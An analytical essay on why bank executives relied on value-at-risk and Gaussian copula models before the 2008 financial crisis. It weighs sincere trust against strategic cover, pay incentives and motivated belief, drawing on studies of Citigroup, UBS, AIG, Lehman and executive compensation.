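# Trust and cover in bank executives' reliance on risk models

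## Risk models in banks and the reasons an executive might rely on them

A bank's risk model estimates how much money the bank's holdings could lose. During the 1990s large banks came to use such models to set limits on their traders, report to their boards and work out how much capital their regulators required. Some of the estimates were far too low. Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), an American hedge fund with two Nobel laureates among its partners, lost most of its capital within a few months in 1998. A decade later, banks lost billions on securities built from American mortgages. *A device for being able to book P&L* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2013) cites losses on one class of these securities of $34 billion at Citigroup, $26 billion at Merrill Lynch and $22 billion at UBS.

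The people who ran these firms may have relied on the models because they believed them, because they wanted something to point to if a decision went wrong, or because they had no reason to look closely while the money came in. Executives would sign the same papers whether they believed a model or used it as cover, so the signed papers don't reveal which was the case.

Charles Prince, Citigroup's chief executive from 2003 to 2007, testified to the official American inquiry into the financial crisis that being told the bank was putting $40 billion of AAA-rated paper on a $2 trillion balance sheet "would not in any way have excited my attention", HousingWire reported. AAA is the highest grade that credit rating agencies award. His statement fits two explanations equally well. He may have trusted the grade and the modelling behind it, or he may have relied on the grade as a defence, since few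 people would blame a chief executive for not questioning paper with the top rating.

### What the models did

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio has a stated probability of not exceeding over a set period. If L is the loss over the period, the 99% VaR is the smallest number v for which P(L ≤ v) is at least 0.99. A ten-day 99% VaR of $100 million means the portfolio is expected to lose more than $100 million in about one ten-day period out of a hundred.

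VaR doesn't measure how large losses could be beyond its threshold, so it can entirely miss tail risk, the risk of a rare, very large loss. Suppose that a bank sells insurance against an event with a 0.5% chance of happening in any ten days. In 99.5% of periods the bank keeps the premium and pays nothing, so the contract's ten-day 99% VaR shows no loss, whether the payout would be $10 million or $10 billion.

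VaR mattered all the more because regulators built it into capital requirements. A capital requirement is the minimum share of a bank's funding that must come from its owners, so that losses fall on them before they reach depositors and other lenders. (The rules of the 1990s counted some kinds of long-term debt as well.) The Basle Committee, in its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996), let banks calculate the charge for their trading risks with their own models. The Committee, a body of central banks and supervisors whose name people now spell "Basel", asked for a daily 99% VaR based on a ten-day price shock and at least a year of data. The charge was then the larger of two numbers:

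charge = max(yesterday's VaR, 3 × average VaR over the preceding 60 business days)

A bank with a VaR of $100 million yesterday and an average of $80 million would need $240 million of capital against its trading book, three times the average. If its model had predicted past losses badly, supervisors could raise the multiplier above three.

Banks had a reason to want to use internal models whether or not anyone believed the numbers. Using the actual portfolios of several major banks, the Basle Committee (1996) estimated that internal models would generally produce a lower capital charge than the standard formula. The Committee thought this was appropriate because the models gave credit for diversification and the lower charge would encourage banks to build good models.

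The same Committee published a list of the models' flaws. Market prices have "fat tails", meaning that extreme moves happen more often than the usual bell curve implies. Volatilities and correlations can change abruptly, and no model adequately captures exceptional events. An executive who knew of these flaws after 1996 could still have relied on VaR honestly. The Committee offered the multiplier of three as an allowance for them, and the executive could have believed it was big enough. The allowance proved too small, and after the crisis the Basel Committee acknowledged in *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* that the 1996 framework had failed to capture some key risks.

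Banks needed a different kind of model for mortgage and corporate debt. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a security that passes on the income from a pool of loans or bonds to investors in layers, or tranches. The lowest tranche absorbs the first losses and earns the most interest. The highest, often called "super-senior", loses money only if a large part of the pool defaults. Its value therefore depends on how likely the loans are to default together. The Gaussian copula is a family of models used to estimate that likelihood.

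MacKenzie and Spears (2013), in *The Formula That Killed Wall Street*, trace the family back to Oldrich Vasicek, a probability theorist who worked out a simple case between 1987 and 1991. Take a very large pool of equal loans, each with default probability p, and let ρ be the correlation between the asset values of any two borrowers. The share of loans that default, L, then follows

P(L ≤ x) = N( [√(1−ρ) · N⁻¹(x) − N⁻¹(p)] / √ρ )

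where N is the cumulative normal distribution. Set p at 2%, roughly the five-year default risk of a company with a low investment-grade rating. The expected loss is 2% of the pool whatever the correlation. But consider the chance that more than 30% of the pool defaults, which is the sort of event that threatens a top tranche. With ρ at 0.1 the formula puts it at about 1 in 2.3 million. With ρ at 0.3 it is about 1 in 630, and with ρ at 0.6 about 1 in 76. One input, which nobody could observe directly, moves the answer by a factor of 30,000.

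The rating agencies chose the correlation between mortgage-backed securities largely by judgment. MacKenzie and Spears report that when Standard & Poor's introduced its copula system in 2001, it used a correlation of 0.3 for two such securities from the same sector, the same figure it used for two companies in the same industry.

The models then fed into one another. *Subprime Crisis* (2008), by the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, describes how this worked at UBS, which held about $50 billion of super-senior tranches on the eve of the crisis. UBS's risk staff gave the tranches' AAA ratings too much weight in their own measurements. The bank therefore treated the positions as "VaR neutral", adding nothing to its total VaR. The positions needed little capital and dropped out of key internal risk reports. The mortgage exposure figures that senior management saw left out hedged positions, even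 where the hedge covered only the first 2 to 4% of losses.

### Who handled them

Quantitative analysts, or "quants", built the models, and some of them privately doubted the copula. Traders used the models to price and hedge deals, and accountants and risk controllers used them to check the traders. A chief risk officer ranked above all these groups, and the chief executive and the board ranked above the chief risk officer.

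Even executives of the same rank differed in how far they trusted risk models. In *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, Mikes studied the chief risk officers of fifteen large international banks between June 2006 and June 2007, just before the crisis. Eight were enthusiasts, who thought risk numbers reliable enough to help judge performance and set bonuses. Seven were sceptics, who read the numbers as signs of a trend and often overrode them with the judgment of experienced staff. Heavy dependence on models was therefore a choice. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008), a review of eleven large firms by regulators from five countries, found that the firms that fared better had compared many measures of risk and changed their assumptions quickly.

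A chief executive might never see a model. Any trust that Prince, who began his career as a lawyer, placed in a model was largely trust in a person who vouched for it. In the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Interview of Charles O. Prince* (2010), he describes a Monday meeting of ten or twelve senior managers at which the chief risk officer took his turn to report. Prince had appointed that officer himself, and regulators often told him that the man was the best risk manager on Wall Street.

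### The principal-agent problem

A principal-agent problem arises when someone (the agent) acts for others (the principals) whose interests differ from the agent's and who cannot fully observe what the agent does. A bank executive has several groups of principals. Cheng, Raina and Xiong, economists who study the beliefs of Wall Street staff, list shareholders, creditors, taxpayers and society at large among the outsiders with a stake in a bank's risks.

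These outsiders have different interests. Shareholders collect the profits of a gamble and can lose no more than the value of their shares, so they may welcome a risk that creditors would refuse. Taxpayers gain little from the gamble and may have to pay for a rescue. None of them can inspect the trading book, so they rely on the bank's reports, and much of the information about risk in those reports comes from the bank's models.

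An executive can therefore use a VaR figure both to understand the bank's risk and to reassure outsiders about how he or she is managing it. The figure can reassure outsiders very well even when it is a poor guide to the risk.

### Four motives

An executive who trusts a risk model relies on it because they believe its output is accurate enough to act on, even if they know the model is imperfect. Similarly, an engineer can trust a bridge calculation that ignores the wind if the wind is light.

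Strategic cover means relying on a model because it will justify the decision to others if things go wrong, whether or not one believes the model. An executive who relies on a model for cover may privately disbelieve it or may never have formed an opinion. The motive can be innocent. For example, a quarter of the risk officers who responded to Mikes thought regulatory compliance was the main reason to quantify operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems.

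In pay-driven risk-taking, an executive relies on a model because the positions it permits raise the executive's pay, while other people bear much of any eventual loss. The model's accuracy matters little to this motive. It differs from cover in that the executive benefits while the bet is succeeding, whereas cover protects the executive when a bet fails.

A self-serving belief, which economists call a motivated belief, is one that a person holds sincerely but partly because it is pleasant or profitable to hold. Executives who hold such beliefs and executives who genuinely trust a model differ in where their beliefs came from and how hard those beliefs are to change.

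An executive can have several of these motives at once. A bank president might believe VaR on ordinary days, know that it leaves out crashes, keep using it because the regulator accepts it, and collect a bonus at the end of the year. A motive was at work if removing it would have changed the decision.

### Trust in a model is not optimism about houses

Much of the evidence on what bankers believed concerns house prices. Cheng and colleagues, for instance, examined the personal home purchases of about 400 mid-level managers in the mortgage securities business. This is a sensible way to find out whether the managers expected a crash, but it doesn't show what they thought of the Gaussian copula. Someone who believes that house prices always rise can buy a second home without ever having heard of a copula, or hold mortgage securities while thinking the copula is rubbish.

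Managers can also become less optimistic about a market while remaining confident that their bank is protected from it. According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, the managers of UBS's fixed income business saw signs that the American housing market was deteriorating but still thought their strategies carried relatively low risk. They continued to trust the hedges, the ratings and the tranche structure that were meant to protect the bank from housing losses.

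### What each motive predicts

If the motives differ, they should leave different evidence. The table shows what to expect from an executive who acts on only one of them.

| Motive | The executive's own investments | Response to evidence that the model is wrong | Choice among rival models | Response to a change in liability or pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine trust | Keeps money in the bank's shares and in assets that the model rates as safe | Investigates, then cuts positions even at a cost | Picks the model with the best record, even if it shows more risk | Changes little |
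| Strategic cover | No firm prediction: sells if privately doubtful, does nothing if indifferent | Keeps the model while regulators, auditors and rivals accept it | Picks the model that is easiest to defend, usually the standard one | Responds to liability: drops the model once it no longer protects |
| Pay-driven risk-taking | Takes cash out and sells shares as early as contracts allow | Ignores it unless losses would arrive before the bonus | Picks the model that permits the largest positions or the most immediate profit | Responds to pay: takes less risk if the bank defers or reclaims bonuses |
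| Self-serving belief | Keeps the money in, and may add to it | Explains it away or avoids looking, and changes late | Picks a flattering model and sincerely thinks it the better one | Becomes more accurate, slowly, as the personal stake shrinks |

None of these tests isolates a single motive. Personal investments can distinguish executives who believed in the models from those who did not, but not genuine trust from self-serving belief, since both kinds of believer keep their money invested. Bankers also sell shares for unrelated reasons, such as diversifying their savings. The capital rules make the choice among models hard to interpret, because a bank that sincerely preferred its own model would have made the same application to the regulator as one that merely wanted the lower capital charge. Changes in liability or pay would be the most revealing test if they came alone, but after 2008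 they coincided with overwhelming evidence that the models had failed, so an executive with any of the four motives had a reason to behave differently.

The studies also cover people of different ranks. Cheng and colleagues studied vice presidents and managing directors, Mikes studied chief risk officers, and MacKenzie and Spears draw on interviews with quants, traders, brokers, regulators and rating agency staff. These people knew different things and faced different rewards, so a result for one group may not hold for the next one up. Even if we knew that every quant at Citigroup thought the copula worthless, we would learn very little from it about Prince, who told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that in August 2007 he did not know the bank held the super-senior positions at all.

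## The view that executives believed their models

On the most charitable account of the crisis, bank executives relied on their models because they thought the models were right. The executives were wrong, but so were their customers, their regulators and the rating agencies. Economists who hold this view have to explain how so many well-informed people could overlook the same danger at once.

### Neglected risk

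Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2012), in *Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation, and Financial Fragility*, offer one explanation. They assume that people consider only the most likely outcomes and ignore the rest. They also assume that investors badly want safe assets and can't find enough, so banks can profit by creating them from risky loans.

Suppose, for example, that a pool of loans will pay $120 in a boom, $90 in a mild downturn and $60 in a severe recession, which is the least likely outcome. A bank that considers the recession can sell $60 of safe claims, because the pool will pay at least that much whatever happens. If nobody thinks of the recession, the worst case anyone considers is $90, so the bank sells $90 of claims. Without anyone lying, it has sold 50% more "safe" claims than the loans can support. In a recession, the holders get two-thirds of what the bank promised them.

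In the model, people start to think about a recession when bad news makes one more likely than a mild downturn, even if a recession is still unlikely. Investors who bought the claims for their safety then try to sell, and the price collapses if the banks have too little spare money to buy the claims back.

Gennaioli and colleagues use this theory to argue against the idea that banks knew the risks and were gambling on a government rescue. They point out that before the summer of 2007, the price of insurance against a bank's default implied that banks were almost completely safe. This is weak evidence, because a rescue protects a bank's creditors, so the insurance would also have been cheap if everyone had expected one. Their better evidence is that banks lent money to hedge funds against mortgage securities and asked for very little extra collateral, which would be odd if the banks thought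 the securities were bad.

But one of their own results limits what we can learn about bankers from the theory. They rework the model so that the bankers know about the recession and only the customers overlook it, and the same boom and crash can follow. If the profits in good times are large enough, a banker who knows the danger still puts everything into making the securities. Too many "safe" securities followed by a panic would therefore not show whether the bankers knew.

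It is also hard to believe that professionals simply forgot that house prices could fall. Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2015), in *Neglected Risks*, try to explain why people neglect even fairly likely losses. They use an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who called it representativeness. In this version, people overrate whichever outcome the latest news has made more likely than before. Let π be the original probability of a loss and n the amount of good news since then (n = 1 gives the news as much weight as the original beliefs). Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the factor by which people shrink the odds of the outcome that the news doesn't bring to mind. After good news, they put the probability of a loss at

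πδ / (1 − π + n + πδ)

A rational person has a δ of 1. If π is 20% and n is 1, the rational person lowers their estimate of the probability of a loss to 10%. Someone with a δ of 0.1 lowers it to about 1%, and someone with a δ of zero lowers it to zero. The good news justifies some of the drop, but the last two people lower their estimates much too far.

The same habit delays their reaction to bad news. As δ approaches zero, investors in this example ignore the danger until they have seen more than one piece of bad news for every nine pieces of good news, and then they panic. Gennaioli and colleagues suggest this is why investors stayed calm when the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008 but panicked when Lehman Brothers failed that September.

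### What analysts wrote before the crash

Documents from the time give some idea of what people in the industry thought. *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) reprints a forecast that Lehman's mortgage analysts published in August 2005. It covers a pool of subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit records) from the second half of that year.

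| Scenario | House prices | Probability | Loss on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Rise 11% a year for the life of the pool | 15% | 1.4% |
| (No name) | Rise 8% a year for the life of the pool | 15% | 3.2% |
| Base | Growth slows to 5% a year by the end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% |
| Pessimistic | No growth for three years, then 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | Fall 5% a year for three years, then rise 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

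The analysts understood the loans well. House prices later fell further than in the meltdown scenario, and by 2012 forecasters expected losses of about 22% on similar loans, roughly in line with the table. The analysts also knew which investors would suffer, and that only the meltdown scenario threatened any of the AAA tranches.

Lehman's analysts went wrong in the probabilities they assigned, shown in the third column. These give an expected loss of 6.0%, barely more than in the base case. If you swap the probabilities of the base case and the meltdown, the expected loss rises to 11.2% without any change in the loans. The long record of American house prices gave little support to Lehman's probabilities. Foote and colleagues cite the economist Robert Shiller's calculation that prices rose by less than 1% a year after inflation between 1890 and 2004. Lehman's analysts put an 80% probability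 on growth of 5% a year or more before adjusting for inflation.

Analysts elsewhere were just as hopeful, and slow to change their minds. JPMorgan's analysts reported "stronger stabilization signs" in January 2007 and "Near bottom" in September. The title of their November report began "UGLY!"

Foote and colleagues conclude that the industry was sincerely wrong about house prices and did not set out to deceive anyone. The forecasts also count against the strongest version of the neglected-risk theory, in which people overlook a risk entirely, because Lehman's analysts considered and named a meltdown scenario but underestimated its probability and size.

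The Lehman forecast is weak evidence of trust in models, however. The loss model took the path of house prices as an input, and the analysts supplied the probabilities themselves. They could have kept the same model, changed the 5% probability to 40% and told their clients to sell.

### A model that was wrong

The CDO models are a better example of misplaced trust, because the mistake was in the models themselves. These CDOs typically held 90 to 100 low-rated tranches of other mortgage securities. According to Foote and colleagues, the analysts who assessed CDOs worked separately from the mortgage analysts and didn't model house prices at all. They looked at past market data, such as the price of insuring the tranches against default, saw that the tranches had rarely got into trouble at the same time, and assumed this would continue. Their data included no nationwide fall in house prices,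 so they could not work out what effect one would have.

Fewer than 10% of the AAA securities that banks created directly from mortgages in 2006 lost money, compared with about 90% of the AAA tranches of that year's mortgage CDOs. Foote and colleagues think this difference is hard to explain by the rating agencies' fees, since issuers paid for both sets of ratings and only one set failed.

The argument is good but not decisive, because a conflict of interest does more harm where there is more room for judgment. An agency could check its mortgage model against detailed records of individual loans, but MacKenzie and Spears found that it chose the correlation in its CDO model largely by judgment. The same fee could therefore have had little effect on the ratings of mortgage securities but a large effect on those of CDOs.

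UBS had both kinds of analyst. In 2005 its mortgage analysts published reports showing that even a small fall in house prices would wipe out the BBB tranches of subprime deals, while the bank was creating and buying CDOs made of such tranches. Foote et al. don't know why the mortgage analysts didn't warn their colleagues. They suspect nobody would have listened, or the analysts had no incentive to speak up. If so, the executives may have sincerely trusted the CDO figures, but only because a better forecast didn't reach them through the bank's organisation.

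### Optimism in the loan-loss reserves

Analysts who write for clients may write what the clients want to hear. Silipo, Verga and Hlebik (2023), in *Managerial Beliefs and Banking Behavior*, looked instead at the reserves that banks keep against loans they expect to go bad. Managers have some discretion over the amount, and optimistic managers will tend to set aside less.

The researchers used quarterly accounts of 8,890 American banks from 2000 to 2019. They predicted each bank's reserve from its balance sheet, the state of the economy and rough measures of its managers' ability and appetite for risk. They treated the gap between this prediction and the actual reserve as a measure of the managers' beliefs. If they predicted $10 million and the bank held $8 million, they would count its managers as optimists.

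By this measure, the typical bank was optimistic before 2007, pessimistic during the crisis and optimistic again from 2012. Optimistic banks later lent more, took on more debt relative to their capital and held riskier assets. The measure moved more in a sample of 50 banks that had changed their chief executive than at similar banks that had kept theirs, which is some evidence that it partly reflects the people in charge.

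Silipo and colleagues also found that errors in forecasting loan losses jumped in 2007-2008, and they conclude that the crisis took managers by surprise. The evidence is indirect because the researchers had no record of the managers' own forecasts. They measured the errors as the differences between actual losses and their own equation's predictions. The equation uses the banks' reserves, so its errors are some evidence that managers also failed to foresee the losses. But a manager who foresaw the crash and kept reserves low to protect that year's profit would look the same in the data as one who didn't foresee it.

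There are other reasons why a low reserve might not mean misplaced optimism. The accounting rules of the time required banks to reserve for losses that were already probable, so a manager who merely feared a crash had limited scope to prepare for it. Managers also use reserves to smooth profits from year to year. And banks with surprisingly low reserves generally lost less afterwards, which suggests that their managers often had favorable information about their borrowers. However, the most optimistic and the most pessimistic banks both lost more than the equation predicted.

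The study therefore gives moderate support to the claim that optimism was widespread, but it shows little about trust in risk models.

### Enthusiasts and sceptics

Even the chief risk officers who oversaw the models did not all trust them. Mikes sorted the officers into enthusiasts and sceptics by scoring their answers to questions about what models could do. Most agreed that models worked for consumer lending. For harder cases, such as operational risk and threats to the bank's strategy, about half thought modelling was useful and the rest said it didn't help.

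The enthusiasts tried to put all the necessary judgment into a model's design, so that people could act on the result with little argument. The sceptics kept their models simple and argued about the results. One sceptic told Mikes that you should compare a model's output with what you expected, and investigate any difference before the model fails. The chief credit officer of another bank worried that models could encourage people "not to look at the case financials closely".

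Risk officers who doubted the models could still be influential. Four of the sceptics were among the eight officers most involved in their banks' big decisions. This makes it more likely that the enthusiasts really trusted the models, rather than professing trust because their position required it.

Executives may also have trusted their models out of professional habit. The strongest enthusiasts came from banks with large investment banking operations, which had used VaR for years on assets with plenty of price data. Trust that is reasonable for currencies can be rash for mortgage CDOs. Mikes added that banks had developed most of their models during the easy credit conditions of 1998 to 2006, and that few modelling experts had worked through several long crises.

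Mikes finished the research before the crisis, so hindsight couldn't affect the risk officers' answers, an advantage over anything bankers told an inquiry after the crash. But the answers are only what the officers chose to tell a researcher, and Mikes didn't try to work out which officers' banks later lost less.

### Cassano's assurance

Joseph Cassano, who ran the Financial Products division of the American insurer AIG, made the best-known statement of confidence from the period. His division had sold protection on nearly $80 billion of super-senior CDO tranches, promising to pay the buyers if the tranches defaulted. In August 2007, thirteen months before the American government had to rescue AIG, he told investors on a call that it was hard to see any reasonable scenario in which the company would lose even one dollar on these contracts.

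Cassano may well have believed his answer and still been wrong about which risk mattered. His division's model estimated how much the underlying assets would lose through defaults, and by that measure the tranches looked almost free of risk. But many of the contracts also required AIG to hand over collateral when the tranches' market value fell, and those demands drained its cash. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report says the division decided in early 2006 to stop selling new protection on subprime CDOs because lending standards had slipped, but kept the contracts it already had. That decision is consistent with a sincere belief that the older loans were sound.

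However, Goldman Sachs had demanded $1.8 billion of collateral from AIG about two weeks before the call, and the executives didn't tell the investors. Any sign of doubt could have hurt AIG's share price and prompted other buyers to demand collateral too. Cassano had good reason to sound certain whether or not he was, so his statement is weak evidence of what he believed.

Lehman's forecast has the same problem, since Lehman's clients bought mortgage securities. But an analyst who cared only about sales would hardly have published a loss estimate of 17.1%. The desire to sell is more likely to have affected the probabilities, because clients could check the loss estimates against the record of earlier loans but had no similar way to check whether a meltdown had a 5% chance of happening.

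### Where the low probabilities came from

A banker might think a crash unlikely because a model implied it, because recent history suggested it, or because it was convenient to think so. Only the first is trust in a model, and even then history has an influence, because a model built on data from years without a national fall in house prices will tend to make such a fall look unlikely.

Recent history can explain a lot of the optimism, but anyone could have looked further back. John Paulson, a hedge fund manager with no background in mortgages, and his colleague Paolo Pellegrini studied house prices back to 1975. They found that prices had risen by 1.4% a year after inflation until 2000 and by over 7% a year in the next five years. Prices would have to fall by almost 40% to return to the old trend. Paulson bet on a fall and made $15 billion, as Foote and colleagues recount.

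The optimists were not necessarily all fooling themselves, since people with no bonus at stake made the same mistake as the bankers. Academic economists were also divided over whether house prices were too high. According to a Cato Institute review, the surveys collected in Gennaioli and Shleifer's *A Crisis of Beliefs* show that central banks as well as investors were too optimistic before the crisis. Some insiders also backed their optimism with their own money. The securitisation managers bought homes, and LTCM's partners invested in their own fund.

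Given this, convenience isn't needed to explain why executives believed their models, but it may still have played a part. Gerardi, Foote and Willen note in *Reasonable People Did Disagree* that borrowers and lenders both used optimistic price forecasts to justify riskier and riskier loans. When respectable forecasts disagree, a lender can choose the one that lets the business grow and sincerely believe it. The economist Roland Bénabou has modelled how whole organisations can come to share such beliefs.

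A chief executive who saw only the final rating or VaR total could honestly trust it even if someone further down had chosen its assumptions to help sales.

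## The view that pay rewarded risks the models missed

Other critics focus less on what executives believed than on how banks paid them. They argue that banks rewarded executives for taking risks of rare but very large losses and took little back when the losses came, so an executive gained nothing by asking what a model left out. This principal-agent account of the crisis could be true even if nobody trusted VaR or the Gaussian copula.

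### Bonuses without repayment

The chief economist of the International Monetary Fund gave the best-known version of this view two years before the crisis, in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (Rajan 2005). Rajan started with the bank managers of the 1950s and 1960s, who earned largely fixed salaries. Regulation kept competition weak, and depositors might run from a badly managed bank. Managers had a lot to lose from a risky loan and little to gain, so they were extremely conservative. After deregulation, investors wanted managers who would compete for high returns, and offered them pay that rose a lot after a good year and fell much less after a bad one. Rajan mainly had fund managers in mind, but thought competition had pushed bankers' pay in the same direction.

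Wall Street bonuses generally depended on the year's results, and firms paid the largest share immediately. Some firms deferred part of the money or paid it in stock, but Prager, in *The Financial Crisis of 2007/8*, knew of none that made employees repay a bonus if their trades later lost money. At the end of 2007, Morgan Stanley wrote off $9.4 billion in a single quarter but increased its bonus pool by 18%, saying that many employees had had an excellent year. Its chief executive, John Mack, took no bonus for 2007 but kept the $40 million he had received for 2006.

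Many hedge funds have a "high-water mark", a rule that the manager must earn back past losses before taking another performance fee. The hedge fund manager David Einhorn (2008) complained in *Private Profits and Socialized Risk* that investment banks gave their staff about half of revenue with no such mark, and more than half in difficult times to stop them leaving. He also said that the banks used VaR to justify having so little capital.

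Some investment banks had capital worth only 3 to 4% of their assets, so a small fall in the value of those assets could wipe out the banks' owners. *Risk taking incentives and the GFC* explains that lenders normally restrain this sort of risk-taking by charging more for their money, because they share the losses but not the profits. A lender who expects the government to rescue the bank has less reason to charge more. Taleb (2009), a former trader and longstanding critic of VaR, told a congressional committee that banks routinely lose all their past earnings in a single crisis, after which society bails them out and the people who took the risks keep their old bonuses.

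### Tail risk that passes for skill

Investors use the word "alpha" for returns above what a manager's risks would justify. They will pay a lot for it, because they can get the ordinary return on shares from an index fund for a fee of a fraction of a percent. Few managers can produce alpha, and Rajan argued that those who cannot produce it may fake it by taking on tail risk, which earns a steady premium in most years and causes a huge loss in a few.

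Rajan (2008), in *Bankers' pay is deeply flawed*, gave the example of AAA tranches of CDOs, which paid 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points a year more than similar AAA corporate bonds. A manager holding $1 billion of these tranches would earn an extra $5 million to $6 million a year. If the manager reported only the rating, the extra return would seem to carry no extra risk.

The returns of hedge funds that practised fixed-income arbitrage, LTCM's main business, fit the pattern Rajan describes. Their worst month between 1990 and 1997 was an average loss of 2.58%. They lost 6.45% in September 1998 and another 6.09% in October.

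Landier, Sraer and Thesmar write in *Financial Risk Management* that risk controllers are supposed to stop a bank from counting the whole premium as income, and to make sure it sets aside enough capital for the eventual loss. Guerdon Associates' *Is a reminder needed to incorporate risk management into executive pay?* quotes UBS's admission that its pay system had not effectively made a similar distinction, between returns from skill and returns from cheap funding. A trader could therefore borrow cheaply, buy something that paid a bit more, and collect a bonus on the difference.

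Rajan thought investors had too little reason, and sometimes too little power, to insist on better contracts. A good short-term record brings in new money, which benefits a fund's existing investors by spreading the fund's costs. A manager who fails along with everyone else can blame the market and find another job. The columnist Martin Wolf, in a passage Varma reproduces in *Compensation of bankers (and their regulators)*, pointed out that a bank that reformed pay on its own would also lose talented staff to its rivals.

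Low interest rates increased the temptation to take risks. Suppose a $1 billion fund pays its manager 20% of any return above zero. If safe bonds yield 5%, the manager can earn $10 million without taking any risk. If they yield 1%, roughly where American short-term rates stood in 2003, the manager earns only $2 million from holding them.

Kohn (2005), a Federal Reserve governor, gave the Fed's side of the argument in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper*, at the conference where Rajan spoke. He appealed to what he called the Greenspan doctrine, which relied on private interest and technological change. On this view, shareholders and lenders would watch managers closely because their own money was at stake.

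### A worked example

Suppose a bank can sell insurance against a rare event. It collects $2 million every year, and each year there is a 0.8% chance that it has to pay out $400 million. The average payout is $3.2 million, so the bank loses $1.2 million a year on average and should refuse the trade.

The payout is too unlikely to affect the one-year 99% VaR, which shows no loss. That figure is correct, so checking the calculation would not change it. Experience is unlikely to reveal the risk either. The chance of going seven years without a payout is 0.992⁷, or about 94.5%, and you would have to watch the position for 87 years to have a better than even chance of seeing one.

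Suppose an executive receives 5% of the position's profit every year, which is $100,000 in a good year. If the payout comes, the bank fires the executive and closes the position. The table shows the average outcome over seven years under three pay contracts. The bank's average loss before bonuses is about $8.2 million under each contract.

| Contract | Executive's average total pay from the position |
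|---|---|
| The bank pays the bonus each year and never reclaims it | $678,000 |
| The bank holds all bonuses for seven years and cancels them if the payout comes | $662,000 |
| The executive bears 5% of losses as well as receiving 5% of profits | −$410,000 |

The first contract rewards the executive for a trade that loses the bank money, and the second is hardly any better. Rajan wanted banks to hold a large part of each bonus in escrow until the outcome of the risks was known, but under this contract the executive still collects everything 94.5% of the time. Escrow would work better against risks likely to cause losses within a few years, as the risk in mortgage CDOs did. For very rare losses, investors need to know what the manager is holding. Young (2008), in *Investors Need More Hedge Fund Transparency*, replied to Rajan that hedge fund managers could use the same kind of trade, since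 they typically take 20% of excess returns and are paid long before the fund collapses.

The third contract would work if the executive could pay, but 5% of the loss is $20 million. Rajan's earlier proposal was more modest. In the speech version of the 2005 paper, *The Greenspan Era* (2005), he suggested that top managers might invest about 10% of their pay in the assets they managed and leave it there until a year after they quit. He admitted that this was no cure-all, because LTCM had failed even though its managers owned large stakes in the fund.

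A believer, a cover-seeker and a bonus-seeker would all approve the insurance trade. The believer would conclude that the position is safe because it has a VaR of zero and several years of profits. The cover-seeker would approve it because it is within the bank's limits and the paperwork is in order, and the bonus-seeker would approve it for the $100,000 a year.

### What happened at banks that paid for risk

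The example fits a trader or the head of a trading division better than a chief executive. *Executive Compensation and Business Policy Choices at U.S. Commercial Banks* (DeYoung, Peng and Yan, 2010) studied 200 chief executives at 134 large American banks between 1994 and 2006. They received about $5.5 million a year on average, including $1.2 million in bonuses and $2.8 million in shares and options. A chapter from New York University's Stern School of Business suggests that senior managers' pay may have followed performance more closely in finance than in many other industries. It locates the problem of fake alpha in the bonus pools for highly paid financial professionals.

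DeYoung and colleagues therefore looked at shares and options. An option lets its holder buy a share at a fixed price. The holder gains more the further the share price rises above that level, but can choose not to buy if it falls below, so options are usually worth more when the share price is more volatile. The researchers measured this effect with "vega", the amount an executive's wealth rises when the annual volatility of the bank's shares rises by one percentage point. For the typical chief executive, it was about $63,000.

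Banks whose chief executives had a higher vega took more risk. A vega 10% higher went with:

- 3.1% more exposure to swings in the whole market
- 6.7% more money set aside for bad loans
- 21.9% more private mortgage securities, meaning those without the backing of a government-sponsored agency.

The researchers thought the last figure was too high, because about a third of their observations were of banks that held no such securities. A method that allowed for this gave an increase of 10.3%. The average bank had 1.6% of its assets in these securities, so the increase would raise that share to about 1.8%.

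The researchers assumed that a chief executive's salary and years in the job affected the bank's risk only through share-based incentives, so that they could separate the effect of pay on risk from the effect of risk on pay. I doubt this assumption would convince a sceptic, since a chief executive who has held the job for twenty years might be cautious for other reasons. The link with mortgage securities was also only weakly significant in the researchers' preferred version of the analysis.

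DeYoung and colleagues also inferred that executives knew about the risks "to at least some extent" and that optimistic ratings hadn't misled the banks. The researchers reasoned that if executives had thought private mortgage securities were safe, those with the most to gain from risk would have had no special reason to buy them.

This is reasonable but limited. An executive could know that private securities were riskier than government-backed ones and still badly underestimate how risky they were. The study also left out securities built from other mortgage securities, including the mortgage CDOs on which the models failed worst, because few banks in the sample held them. And vega rewards visible swings in the share price, whereas the insurance trade above produces steady profits until disaster strikes.

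Boyallian and Ruiz-Verdú, in *Leverage, CEO Risk–Taking Incentives, and Bank Failure during the 2007–2010 Financial Crisis*, used firm failure as a measure that could capture tail risk. They measured chief executives' incentives in 2006 at 129 large American financial firms. Nineteen of the firms failed by the end of 2010, counting those, such as Bear Stearns, that regulators helped to sell.

Vega didn't predict failure, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz had likewise found no link between vega and banks' performance in the crisis. "Delta", the amount a chief executive gained when the share price rose by 1%, did predict failure, mostly at firms with a lot of debt. In the researchers' simplest model that allowed for debt, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of delta raised the chance of failure by 9 percentage points at a heavily indebted firm and by 5 points at a less indebted one. The overall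 failure rate was 15%. With other sets of controls and firms, the increase ranged from 5 to 23 points at heavily indebted firms and from 1 to 8 points at the others.

With only nineteen failures, these numbers are rough. They are also hard to interpret, because a chief executive with a high delta has a lot of money in the bank's shares, as you would expect of someone who sincerely believes the bank is safe. That belief might also lead them to borrow heavily and buy more CDOs. The result is consistent with pay driving risk, but confidence could also explain both the large shareholding and the risk-taking. Boyallian and Ruiz-Verdú tried to control for differences in chief executives' appetite for risk by including their age and outside wealth, and they accept that these are imperfect measures.

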